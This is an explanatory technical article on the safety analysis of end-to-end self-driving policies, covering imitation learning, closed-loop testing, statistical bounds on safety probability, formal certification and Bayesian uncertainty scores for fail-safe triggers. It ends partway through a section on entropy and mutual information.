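# Safety analysis of end-to-end driving policies with uncertainty-triggered fail-safe actions

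## What an end-to-end driving policy is and why its safety is hard to analyse

An end-to-end driving policy is a single learned model that takes in camera images and other sensor readings and outputs steering, braking and acceleration commands, or a short path that a simpler controller follows. The traditional design for a self-driving car divides this work among separate modules. A perception module finds lanes, vehicles and people, a prediction module estimates where the vehicles and people will go, a planning module picks a path, and a control module turns the path into steering, braking and acceleration commands.

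Some end-to-end policies also output an estimate of their uncertainty, and the car can slow down, stop or hand over to a person when that estimate is high. Researchers adopted this approach because nobody has a good way to examine a large driving network and establish that it is safe.

The chain of modules appeals to safety engineers because each module has a stated job, so they can test it alone and, after a crash, look for the one that failed. But modules also pass their errors on to later modules. *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2017 conference paper by McAllister, Gal and colleagues, describes the first death in a car under assisted driving, in which the perception software mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. A planner that receives "sky" as its input has no obstacle to brake for. Training the modules separately also wastes effort, since a perception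 module trained without regard to driving may work as hard on the outline of the clouds as on the car in front. Designers of an end-to-end policy avoid this by training all its parts together for the driving task.

### From a steering angle to a path

Much of the literature goes back to PilotNet, which the chip company Nvidia built in 2015 and 2016. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a nine-layer network with about 250,000 adjustable weights. It takes one image from a front camera and returns one number, 1/r, where r is the radius of the turn. The network uses the inverse because r becomes infinite when the car goes straight. Its training data came from about 72 hours of human driving. On real roads in New Jersey, it steered for about 98% of a typical trip, excluding lane changes and turns, and it covered ten miles of a divided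 highway without driver intervention.

The 98% figure is less impressive than it sounds. In its simulator, the same team counted each human intervention as six seconds. If takeovers on the road lasted as long, 98% would mean one every five minutes.

By 2020 the group had stopped using the steering angle as the network's output. Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) explain in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* that the same angle produces different paths depending on the car, the road surface and the sideways slope of the road, and that it doesn't show where the car is heading next. The later PilotNet outputs a path instead, and a separate controller steers along it. Most current systems do the same, and Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) find in their survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, that paths have become the dominant output in research.

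*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes an Nvidia planner that takes images from several cameras and the car's recent motion, writes a short explanation of the manoeuvre, and then generates about six seconds of path as 64 points. It represents the path as 64 accelerations and 64 curvatures, which a simple motion model converts into positions. PilotNet generated only one curvature (1/r) at a time, with no acceleration. The newest version of the planner, Alpamayo 2 Edge, has two billion parameters according to Nvidia's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026), roughly 8,000 times as many as the 2016 PilotNet.

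Predicting a path instead of a steering angle mostly makes safety analysis easier. Software can compare a path with the edge of the road or the position of a parked van before the car moves, which is impossible with a steering angle alone. The comparison does require some independent knowledge of where the van is. The analysis must also now include the controller that follows the path. Guan and colleagues warn that the controller can hide a policy's weaknesses, and this happened with PilotNet. When the engineers improved the controller so that it followed the predicted path more closely, this exposed faults in the predictions that the earlier controller had hidden.

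### Imitation, and why small errors grow

PilotNet learned by imitation, which remains the main training method for these policies. Engineers record people driving, pair each image with what the driver did, and adjust the network until its output is close to the driver's. The simplest form of this method is called behaviour cloning.

Statistical learning normally assumes that new examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. A driving policy breaks that assumption because its actions affect which images it sees next. If it steers a little too far left, the next image shows the road from an angle that careful human drivers rarely recorded. The policy is more likely to make a mistake there, and the next mistake takes the car even further from the situations in its training data.

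Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get. Suppose a policy departs from the expert's choice with probability ε at each step, measured in the situations that the expert meets. Let J be the expected total cost over T steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Then

$$J(\text{policy}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

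The bound grows with the square of T because each of the T steps has a chance of about ε of being the first departure, and in the worst case every later step also goes wrong, which adds up to T more errors. Suppose a policy decides ten times a second and errs once in 10,000 decisions. Over one minute T is 600, so independent errors would add up to 0.06 mistakes, while the bound is 36.

Some problems do reach this worst case, but driving is often more forgiving because a driver who drifts half a metre can steer back. Ross and colleagues show that where the expert can recover within a few steps, the extra cost grows only in proportion to T, provided the policy's error rate is low in the situations it brings about itself. To achieve this, their method, DAgger, lets the current policy drive, asks the expert what it should have done in each situation it reached, adds those answers to the training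 data, retrains the policy and repeats the process. They tested DAgger in video games, including a kart-racing game, but using it on a public road would mean letting a partly trained policy control a car.

The PilotNet team created the missing views with less effort, by shifting and rotating recorded images so that the car appeared off-centre or askew. They paired each image with a steering command that would bring the car back on course within two seconds. An early trial shows how specific this remedy is to the kind of error in the added images. A small wheeled robot running the network followed a path for a few tens of metres and then drifted off. The team suspected that it had learned to recover from sideways shifts but not from pointing the wrong way. After they added rotated images, the robot stayed on the path.

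NVIDIA now adds a stage of closed-loop reinforcement learning, in which the model drives and is rewarded based on the results. NVIDIA reports that this improved Alpamayo 2 Edge's closed-loop driving by 48.9% over the best version without it. A gain this large suggests that the model still had a lot to learn after imitation training.

### Recorded data and closed loops

A test can reveal compounding error only if it includes this feedback. In a recorded-data test, engineers feed the policy logged images and score its output against what the human driver did. These tests are inexpensive and exactly repeatable, but each new image comes from the human's driving, whatever the policy proposed, so errors cannot compound. In a closed-loop test, the policy's own actions determine the next image. These tests usually run in a simulator, whose accuracy limits how reliable the results are.

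PilotNet's developers built a closed-loop simulator from real video, warping each recorded frame to show the view from wherever the network had steered. For years the simulator's scores tracked performance on the road, but in mid-2019 they kept rising while the real car became less stable (Bojarski et al., 2020). The warping assumed a flat world, so it distorted lampposts and other upright objects, and the networks had learned to use the distortion as a clue to where the human driver had been. To measure the effect, the team recorded the same highway twice, once close to the left edge of the lane and once close to the right. A sound network should return to the centre in both replays, but theirs often kept more than half of the human's offset. A change in the training target reduced this to under 5%.

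Most published evidence on driving policies comes from simulators, including the main safety results for the current planner. *Alpamayo-R1* reports 35% fewer departures from the road and 25% fewer close encounters than a version that only predicts paths, both in closed-loop simulation. Its road tests show that the model responds in 99 milliseconds and can drive in a city, but they don't measure how often it fails. Measuring the rate of rare failures on real roads requires enormous distances. The best PilotNet of 2020 averaged about 500 km of highway between takeovers, which is short enough for a test team to cover many times. Fatal crashes are far rarer. By one estimate, showing an improvement on a road with one fatal accident per 662 million km would take about 6.6 billion km of testing.

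### Nothing in the middle to check

Testing is slow, and inspecting an end-to-end network directly is also difficult. In a modular car, an engineer can check whether the perception module reported a pedestrian, because that is the module's job. PilotNet has no separate perception module to check. Its designers intended the early layers to extract features and the later ones to steer, but *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers* (2017) acknowledges that training the whole network at once leaves no hard boundary between the two functions. There is also no specification for what an individual layer should represent.

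This objection has weakened somewhat since 2016. Guan and colleagues point out that many systems now produce recognisable intermediate outputs, such as an overhead map of occupied space, and still count as end-to-end because training ties those outputs to the final plan. Alpamayo's written explanation is another such output. These outputs help with debugging but do not amount to a specification, because a correct map or a sensible explanation does not guarantee that the system based its path on it. The survey lists mismatch between explanation and action among the known risks.

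Formal verification is meant to avoid this problem by proving a property of the output for a whole set of inputs at once. The usual technique, bound propagation, takes a range of pixel values and computes, layer by layer, a range guaranteed to contain the steering output. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, applied it to lane-keeping in CARLA, an open driving simulator, on two roads at a constant 20 mph. Because the computation required grows with the size of the network, they verified only small copies of a PilotNet-like teacher network, with between 5,152 and 101,888 units each. Planners with billions of parameters are far larger than the networks they verified.

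Describing the inputs may be an even bigger obstacle than size. A proof needs a mathematical description of the inputs it covers, and nobody knows how to write one for "this road, in fog". A set of pixel changes wide enough to include a night-time picture also includes pictures that no camera could produce. Ghalan and colleagues tried a standard physical formula for fog. It reproduced the simulator's fog respectably, but the network reacted to it far more strongly than to the simulator's fog. They settled on blending a clear image with a foggy one from the same spot. This showed, as testing had not, that a policy could look acceptable at both ends of the blend and steer worst somewhere in between. The result still covers only one frame at a time. To connect it to driving, they had to assume how long a steering error persists, and they fitted that figure on one of their two roads. By their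 formula, a steering error of less than one degree, held for about two seconds, puts the car over the lane line.

### Two ways of being unsure

Proving safety is infeasible for large networks and testing is slow, so a more modest aim is to have the policy signal when its output should be trusted less. This requires separating two sources of uncertainty.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more training data could reduce it. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal, 2018) gives the example of a network that has been trained only on highways and then receives an image of a dirt track. The network will still return a steering angle because it has no other way to respond. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or real ambiguity in the situation. For example, a pedestrian standing at the kerb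 may or may not cross. From a million more recordings of pedestrians, the model could learn how often people in that position step out, but not what this one will do.

The two call for different responses. At the kerb a well-trained policy may already be doing the right thing by slowing down, and the doubt is part of ordinary driving. On the dirt track the steering angle itself is suspect, which is the stronger reason to abandon it for something safer. (The boundary is less clean in practice: a better camera, or another second of watching, might settle what the pedestrian intends.)

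An ordinary network has one fixed set of weights, while a Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over weights. The distribution after taking the training data into account is called the posterior. Running the same image through several sets of weights drawn from the posterior gives several answers, which ought to be similar on a familiar road and vary widely on the dirt track. Some planners already have a different kind of randomness. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how Alpamayo turns random noise into a path, so repeated runs can produce different paths even though the weights stay the same. The spread of these paths mainly reflects the variety of driving in the training data, and it could be narrow on a road unlike any in that data.

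### The proposal of 2017 and the loop that followed

The idea of using Bayesian networks for vehicle safety goes back to the 2017 paper by McAllister and colleagues. In its hypothetical example, an oncoming car is about to turn across the path of an automated car at a junction, and the perception software misses the indicator light. A conventional system passes on "not turning" as if it were certain, and the automated car drives ahead. A Bayesian system makes the same mistake but also passes on the uncertainty. The prediction stage then calculates the chance that the oncoming car will turn, and the decision stage makes the automated car wait. The paper reports no driving experiment, and it warns that approximate Bayesian methods can understate uncertainty.

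McAllister and colleagues proposed passing uncertainty between the stages of a pipeline and measuring it chiefly at the intermediate stages, because the final command is a hard decision. Later work largely measured it at the output of a single network instead. *Spatial Uncertainty Sampling for End to End Control* (2018) proposed a Bayesian network for end-to-end control, and *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (2019) argued that such estimates can greatly aid driving decisions. Michelmore and colleagues ran each camera image through a PilotNet-style steering network 128 times, in a simulator at about 15 mph, and alerted an operator when the resulting uncertainty crossed a threshold.

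An alert to an operator is half of a safety mechanism. The full loop runs as follows:

1. The cameras and other sensors deliver an input.
2. The policy produces several sampled predictions for it.
3. A formula reduces their disagreement to an uncertainty score.
4. A trigger compares the score with a threshold.
5. If the score is too high, the car leaves normal driving for a fail-safe action, such as slowing, stopping or handing over control.
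6. When conditions allow, it returns to normal driving.

The last step is hard because a car that has stopped in response to an unfamiliar view still faces that view, so the score may stay high while the car is stopped.

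## Estimating the probability that the policy stays safe in a scenario

To judge whether a trigger and a fail-safe action help, we need to know how often the policy drives safely without them. *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Wicker and four colleagues at Oxford, written in 2019 and presented at the robotics conference ICRA in 2020) defines this as a probability and estimates it in a simulator.

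The framework describes the whole scene at time step k by a state x_k, which includes the position, velocity and acceleration of the car, other vehicles, pedestrians and obstacles. The policy π receives only a camera image, not this state, and returns an action. The simulator then computes the next state. Because traffic and weather vary at random, the same policy can produce different runs from the same starting point.

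The analyst chooses a safe set X, for example all states in which the car is inside its lane and touching nothing, and a time horizon of T steps. The safety probability is then

$$\eta = P(x_k \in X \text{ for every } k = 0, 1, \dots, T \mid \pi)$$

A single step outside X makes the whole run unsafe, even if the car recovers at once.

The Oxford network is Bayesian and produces a distribution over steering angles, but the car takes the most likely angle, so its driving is not random. η therefore reflects the randomness of the world rather than the network's own uncertainty, and engineers can estimate it the same way for a non-Bayesian network.

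Nobody can calculate η exactly for a car that steers by camera, so the method is to simulate n runs and take the fraction that stayed safe as the estimate. Each run works like the toss of a coin with an unknown bias. If θ is the largest acceptable error and γ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it, then a sufficient number of runs is

$$n > \frac{\ln(2/\gamma)}{2\theta^2}$$

For an error of 0.05 with 95% confidence, γ is 0.05 and the formula gives ln(40) / (2 × 0.05²), which rounds up to 738 runs. An error of 0.01 at the same confidence requires 18,445 runs, because five times the precision takes about 25 times as many runs. The formula holds for any true value of η and gives the number of runs in advance, so engineers can spread them over many computers.

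### Rare failures

An error of 0.05 is acceptable for a policy that fails at one roundabout in ten, but too large to be useful for one that is nearly ready for the road. Measuring η to within one in a million requires about 1.8 trillion runs, according to the formula.

The general formula requires more runs than necessary here because it also has to cover policies that fail half the time, whose results vary the most. If a policy never fails in testing, we can calculate a tighter limit. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of N clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/N on the failure rate at 95% confidence. After 738 clean runs the limit is 0.4%, compared with 5% from the general formula. But a limit of one in a million still takes about three million clean runs, or about 4.7 million runs if one fails.

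Even very low failure rates affect the chance of an accident. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) varied the failure rate of a driving policy in a mathematical model of hazards at intersections. With a rate of 10⁻⁵, the chance of an accident within 9,100 hours of operation exceeded 3% in the worst case, while a rate of 10⁻⁶ kept it well below 1%. The paper acknowledges that demonstrating 10⁻⁶ for a component as complex as a driving policy "may be very challenging", and it treats this figure as the joint failure rate of the policy and a separate safety monitor.

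When a test includes some failures, the standard tool is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which comes from the exact binomial distribution. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses it to bound the failure probability of learned control policies and warns against the textbook normal approximation. That approximation is unreliable when failures are rare. After 50 runs without a failure, it gives a failure rate of zero with a margin of error of zero, whereas the exact calculation allows a rate of up to 5.8%.

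Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, describe the result with a whole curve. Their simulated car overtakes one vehicle while another approaches, and it switches from its normal controller to a learned safety controller when the next state looks dangerous. It works from ten numbers, such as positions and speeds, and not from images. After N runs with k failures, they describe the safety probability by the distribution

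$$\text{Beta}(N-k,\; k+1)$$

With an ensemble of five safety controllers, the car crashed or left the road in 2 of 50 runs. The curve for the probability of staying safe is then Beta(48, 3), which has a mean of 0.94 and 5% of its area below 0.88. For the same runs, the Oxford formula gives an estimate of 0.96 with an error of up to 0.19. The lower percentiles of the Beta curve are Clopper–Pearson limits, so if there are no failures in N runs, the 5th percentile corresponds to a failure probability of about 3/N. The Beta curve gives a tighter estimate from a small test than the Oxford formula does, but it doesn't reduce the number of runs needed to rule out rare failures.

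Importance sampling can reduce the number of simulations needed to estimate the probability of failure. The simulator draws scenarios from a distribution in which dangerous ones are more common than in real driving. To correct for this, the analyst weights each failure by the scenario's real frequency divided by its frequency in the test. If a certain kind of cut-in is 1,000 times as common in the test as in real driving, a crash in it counts as a thousandth of a crash. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator of this type with error limits that hold for a finite number of samples. The estimate still misses a failure if the chosen distribution never produces the situation in which it occurs.

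### The roundabout experiment

The Oxford team tested the framework on a single manoeuvre in the CARLA simulator. The car started about ten metres before a roundabout and had to take the first exit without crossing boundaries the researchers had drawn on either side of the route. A modified PilotNet controlled only the steering. It took one 64 × 48 pixel greyscale image as input and chose among steering angles grouped into intervals of 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. CARLA's built-in autopilot supplied the training drives, all at noon in clear weather.

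The team compared three ways of approximating the posterior, which the next section explains, and tested each network in several kinds of weather. The estimated probability of staying safe was 0.766 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 0.91 for variational inference, each with an error margin of 0.05. Monte Carlo dropout was the only method with a perfect score in the training weather. Its estimate was 0.87 across the dry conditions but fell to 0.58 overall when the team included rain.

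Estimating uncertainty more accurately does not by itself make the driving safer. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is the only one of the three methods that approaches the true posterior given enough computation, but the policy using it drove worse than the one using variational inference, by more than the error margins. The team attributes this to the wide spread of its predictions, which put more runs outside the boundaries.

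The rain result depends heavily on how often it rained in the test. The score fell by exactly one third, from 0.87 to 0.58, as it would if a third of the runs were rainy and the network failed all of them. If only a tenth of the runs had been rainy, the same network would have scored about 0.78. The team expected retraining in all weathers to bring Monte Carlo dropout back to a perfect score, but did not test this. They also suggested using such failures to decide which training data to collect next.

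These networks are far smaller than current planners, and none of the figures come from driving on real roads. The experiment is now mainly useful as an example of the method.

### What the estimate depends on

The guarantee in the sample formula covers only the error from running a limited number of simulations. It assumes that the runs are independent, that scenarios occur as often in simulation as they would in real driving, and that the simulator reproduces road conditions accurately.

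The runs must be independent, so *CORE-RL* draws a new starting state and new random disturbances for each one and resets the simulator completely. A test of 738 runs that reuses the same ten traffic patterns may provide little more information than ten runs. The policy must also stay fixed throughout the test. If engineers adjust it after a failure, they cannot include the earlier clean runs in the new count.

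The mix of scenarios is harder to get right, because nobody knows exactly how often each combination of weather, traffic and road layout occurs. Tabbara and colleagues state that their result requires starting states to be drawn from the distribution that the system will meet in use. They also test the complete system, including the switch to the safety controller. This is necessary because a car that brakes when uncertainty is high reaches different situations from one that drives on, so an estimate for the policy alone does not apply to the policy with its trigger.

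Running more simulations does not reduce errors in the simulator itself. Three million clean runs in a simulator with unrealistic rain establish very little about real rain. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) tries to measure the mismatch by computing, for each state variable, a limit on how much the simulator and the real system differ after one step. Each limit holds with a stated probability. The chances that a limit fails add up over the variables, so a system with many variables needs a very reliable limit for each. The limits apply to states such as position and speed, but not to how a wet road looks, which also affects a policy that steers by camera.

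### Scores on recorded data

Testing a policy on recordings of real driving avoids the problem of unrealistic images, but the policy's errors cannot compound. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) examined how much this matters using 82 variants of TransFuser, a policy that uses a camera and a laser scanner. The variants differed in their networks, inputs and amount of training. Each drove 36 routes in CARLA, averaging 1.5 km, and received a driving score, which is route completion reduced by penalties for infractions.

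Scores on recorded data predicted the driving score poorly. Based on simpler tests, an earlier study had recommended two error measures. One counts only large steering errors, and the other judges each error relative to the size of the turn. In the new test, their correlations with the driving score were 0.22 and 0.56, where 1 is perfect. The best existing measure reached 0.61.

Aich and colleagues then gave more weight to errors on images where the model was uncertain. They ran each image through the network several times with Monte Carlo dropout, used the variance u of the predictions to measure epistemic uncertainty, and multiplied the error on that image by a power of u. A weighted sum of several such errors had a correlation of 0.69 with the driving score. Replacing dropout with a deep ensemble raised the correlation to 0.80. The dropout measure therefore accounts for about 48% of the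 variation in driving scores (0.69²), and the ensemble measure for about 64% (0.80²).

This is an improvement, but it may not show that each model's uncertainty reflects its own weaknesses. When the team applied one model's uncertainty weights to all 82 models, the correlation was 0.67 or 0.73, depending on how long that one model had trained. These weights worked about as well as each model's own, which suggests that the weights mostly identify difficult images. Some of the gain may also come from tuning, because the team optimised the weights in the sum.

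They repeated the comparison in the real world on small vehicles, but did not test a full-sized car. In staged indoor scenes with traffic lights and crossing toys, the uncertainty-weighted error predicted performance better than the other measures. On a pedestrian walkway, it predicted the success rate best, but the plain error predicted the driving score better.

NAVSIM's score predicts closed-loop driving better than distance from the human's path does. NAVSIM is a benchmark built on recordings of real traffic, and it checks a planned four-second path for collisions, departures from the road and progress. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published NAVSIM scores with results in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA. Across eight policies, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.90, while distance from the human's path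 had no significant relation to closed-loop results. Eight policies is a small sample, and when Aich and colleagues applied NAVSIM's score to their 82 models, they found a weaker correlation for it than for their own measure.

Even a correlation of 0.90 with the driving score would not make NAVSIM a substitute for estimating η, because the driving score rewards progress as well as safety. NAVSIM's progress component alone had a correlation of 0.83 with the driving score, while its collision component had only 0.45. SafeDrive had the best collision record of the eight policies but came fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly, but they also report that their scoring rules count slow driving separately, so the cause remains unclear. Guan and colleagues recommend reporting at least one score on real recordings together with one closed-loop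 test in which other road users react.

### Calculating a bound instead of counting runs

A certified bound covers every run possible under a mathematical model of the system, whereas simulation covers only a sample. *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti et al., 2021) develops such a bound for the reach-avoid probability, which is the chance that a vehicle reaches a goal region G within N steps and stays inside a safe region S until then.

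The Bayesian network here has learned how the vehicle moves, and it predicts the next state from the current state and the chosen action. Unlike the one in the Oxford driving experiment, it does not steer. The controller is a small ordinary network that receives the vehicle's state as a list of numbers.

The calculation runs backwards from the last step. Let V_k(x) be the probability of success from state x at step k. At step N it is 1 inside the goal and 0 elsewhere. For each earlier step,

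$$V_k(x) = \mathbf{1}_G(x) + \mathbf{1}_S(x)\int V_{k+1}(x')\,p(x' \mid x, \pi_k(x))\,dx'$$

where the indicators 1_G and 1_S equal 1 inside their region and 0 outside it, and p is the Bayesian network's prediction of the next state x′. A state outside both regions gets the value 0, and a safe state gets the average value of the states that may follow it.

Nobody can solve this integral exactly for a neural network, so the algorithm computes a lower bound:

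1. It divides the state space into small cells.
2. For each cell, it draws sets of weights from the posterior and widens each one into a box of similar weights.
3. Bound propagation, the technique described in the previous section, then gives a range that contains the next state for every state in the cell and every set of weights in the box.
4. If the whole range lies in cells that already have a success probability of at least v, the algorithm keeps the box.
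5. The new bound for the cell is v multiplied by the posterior probability of all the boxes it has kept, with a small deduction for noise.

If the boxes hold 90% of the posterior and lead to cells with a bound of 0.8, the new bound is 0.72 before accounting for noise. In the experiments, accounting for noise multiplies the bound by 0.99 for each state variable, or by about 0.96 per step for a vehicle with four. The bound therefore tends to become more pessimistic with every step.

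The table compares the average bound with the share of 100 simulations that succeeded, for starting points close to the goal. The last two columns show the results after Wicker and colleagues retrained the controller to maximize the bound.

| Simulated vehicle | Successful runs | Certified bound | Successful runs, retrained | Certified bound, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding puck, open ground | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
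| Simple car, zigzag course | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Hovercraft, open ground | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

A controller with a low bound may still be safe. The hovercraft succeeded in every simulation with its original controller, but the method could guarantee only 67%. Retraining closed most of the gap, so engineers who intend to certify a controller should probably train it for certification from the start.

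These vehicles have between three and five state variables. The paper's introduction also mentions a "25-dimensional car agent", but the team certified only that a single action would not move it away from the goal. The obstacle to handling more variables is the number of cells, because with m cells per variable and n variables, the algorithm has to process mⁿ cells at every step. At ten cells per variable, four variables make 10,000 cells and 20 variables make 10²⁰. Even the tiny image in the roundabout experiment has 3,072 pixels.

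*Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2023), an extended version of the work, shows how much computation this takes. Certifying a point mass with four state variables over 50 steps took six hours on 90 processor cores, with a Bayesian network of only 50 hidden units. In 48 dimensions the method still gave a bound of 0.5, but again for one step only. The bound was also weaker for deeper networks, averaging 0.81 with one layer and 0.62 with three. Drawing more samples from the posterior raised the three-layer average to 0.87 but took 1.5 times as long to compute.

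On one obstacle course in the same paper, training the Bayesian network by variational inference gave an average bound of 0.40, while Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave 0.21, even though the shares of successful simulations were close, at 0.83 and 0.79. Variational inference tends to understate uncertainty, and here its epistemic uncertainty was five to ten times lower, so the more confident model received the better certificate. The bound is proved with respect to the posterior. If the posterior is too confident, the real vehicle may be less safe than the bound indicates.

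The calculation also draws new weights from the posterior at every step, which may make the policy look safer than it is. Errors that change from step to step can partly cancel out, but a learned model that is wrong about tyre grip is wrong in the same direction throughout the run.

Later work has made progress on long runs. In *Formal Uncertainty Propagation for Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Additive Noise*, Adams, Figueiredo and Laurenti (2025) track a set of probability distributions that is guaranteed to contain the true one. That paper and *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance* (2025) prove that the error can stay bounded over time if the system is contracting, meaning each step brings nearby states closer together. For example, if every step shrinks the existing error to 90% and adds one new unit, the total never exceeds ten units. Lane-keeping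 may behave like this, since a good controller steers back to the centre from either side. Crossing a junction often does not, because a slight difference in timing can determine whether the car goes before or after another vehicle. Adams and colleagues tested their method on neural networks with several hidden layers, but these had fixed weights and separate random noise, so the method does not directly cover Bayesian networks.

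Network size is still the main limit on verification, even for networks with fixed weights. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) improves on earlier closed-loop verifiers by analyzing the controller and the vehicle's motion together over several steps, but it reports that the best existing tools cannot yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of autonomy applications. Repeated simulation and road testing are still the practical ways to estimate the safety of a camera-based driving policy over a whole run.

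## Computing the policy's uncertainty while it drives

A Bayesian policy's uncertainty score comes from comparing the answers of many sets of weights drawn from the posterior. To define the posterior, engineers first choose a prior p(w), usually a normal distribution centred on zero for every weight. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the training data D:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}$$

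The term p(D | w) is the probability that a network with weights w assigns to the recorded actions, so weights that reproduce the human driving well get a larger share of the posterior. The prediction for a new image x is an average over the whole posterior, known as the predictive distribution:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y \mid x, w_t)$$

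The integral covers every combination of weights, about 250,000 dimensions for the first PilotNet, so nobody can compute it exactly. Instead, the computer runs the image through T sampled networks and averages the results. The quality of the uncertainty score depends largely on how those networks are produced.

### Four sources of sampled networks

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats the weights as the position of a ball on a hilly surface, where low ground means high posterior probability. The algorithm gives the ball a random push, follows its motion for a few steps, and accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that corrects for numerical error. Each accepted position gives the weights of one sampled network. *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* used ten steps per push. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the posterior,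 but a run of realistic length may explore only part of the surface. Each step also needs the gradient of the posterior, which is slow to compute for a large network and a large dataset.

Mean-field variational inference is faster because it assumes in advance that each weight has its own independent normal distribution. Training adjusts the means and variances until the combined distribution is as close as possible to the posterior. This doubles the number of values to learn, but drawing a new network afterwards takes almost no computation.

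The independence assumption often makes the result too confident. Suppose the data determine the sum of two weights but not their difference. The true posterior is then a long, narrow ridge, and two independent normal distributions can cover only a short piece of it. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) notes that the method can understate uncertainty between separate groups of training data. A policy trained on data from noon and midnight might therefore be too confident at dusk.

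Dropout is a training technique that sets a random selection of units to zero at each step, so that the network cannot depend on any single unit. Monte Carlo dropout keeps it switched on while the car drives, so each pass zeroes different units, which amounts to using a different set of weights. Loquercio, Segu and Scaramuzza (2019), in *A General Framework for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, explain that the results should vary more on unfamiliar images. A large network develops redundant representations of common images, so losing a few units changes little, but it doesn't develop them for rare images.

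This explanation is plausible, but the amount of variation also depends on the dropout rate. At a fixed rate, the random selection of units varies as much after a million training images as after a thousand, whereas a true posterior would narrow. Engineers can tune the rate, and the Oxford team learned it during training, which gave rates between 8% and 10%. Loquercio and colleagues warn that even with tuning, one can always construct cases in which dropout gives the wrong uncertainty.

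Engineers build a deep ensemble by training several networks on the same task from different random starting weights, not by sampling from a posterior. The method relies on separate training runs reaching different solutions that fit the data about equally well. Keller and colleagues point out that the runs often converge to similar functions, in which case the networks' outputs agree even where they are all wrong.

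### What the samples cost per frame

With any of these methods, running T sampled networks normally takes T passes per image. Michelmore and colleagues processed their 128 passes as one batch, which was fast enough for their simulator's six frames per second. Monte Carlo dropout stores only one set of weights, while a deep ensemble must train and store a separate set for each member. *Mimir* (2025), which describes a driving planner, criticises ensembles of planners for this overhead.

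The Oxford team reduced the computation by making only the last few layers Bayesian. An image goes through the earlier layers once, and only the small final layers run repeatedly. For Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and variational inference, the team took the earlier layers from the network trained with dropout.

The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes that such designs ignore any epistemic uncertainty in the fixed layers. If those layers turn a dirt track into nearly the same features as a highway, every sampled set of final layers receives a familiar input, and the outputs will probably agree. This omission also limits what the Oxford comparison shows about Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. With enough computation, the samples approach the true posterior of the final layers given the fixed layers' features, but not the posterior of the whole driving network.

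### Turning the samples into a score

If each sampled network returns one steering angle y_t, the prediction is their mean ȳ, and the uncertainty is the predictive variance:

$$\text{Var}(y) \approx \frac{1}{\tau} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} y_t^2 - \bar{y}^2$$

The last two terms measure how much the networks disagree. The first term, 1/τ, represents noise in the data. Michelmore and colleagues set τ to 0.00328, which adds about 305 to the variance computed for every image. This constant raises the threshold needed but doesn't help distinguish a clear image from a noisy one.

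A network can instead divide the steering range into classes and assign a probability to each. Michelmore and colleagues used 200 classes of a quarter of a degree. Let p_t(c) be the probability of class c from sampled network t, and let p̄(c) be the average over all T networks. The predictive entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c \bar{p}(c)\,\ln \bar{p}(c)$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. It combines both sources of uncertainty. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual networks leaves the part that comes from disagreement between them, which is the mutual information:

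$$I = H - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(-\sum_c p_t(c)\,\ln p_t(c)\right)$$

A policy with only two actions, left and right, shows the difference. The table gives the scores for two sampled networks in three situations.

| First network (left, right) | Second network (left, right) | Entropy of the average | Average entropy of each network | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.05 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
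| 0.95, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

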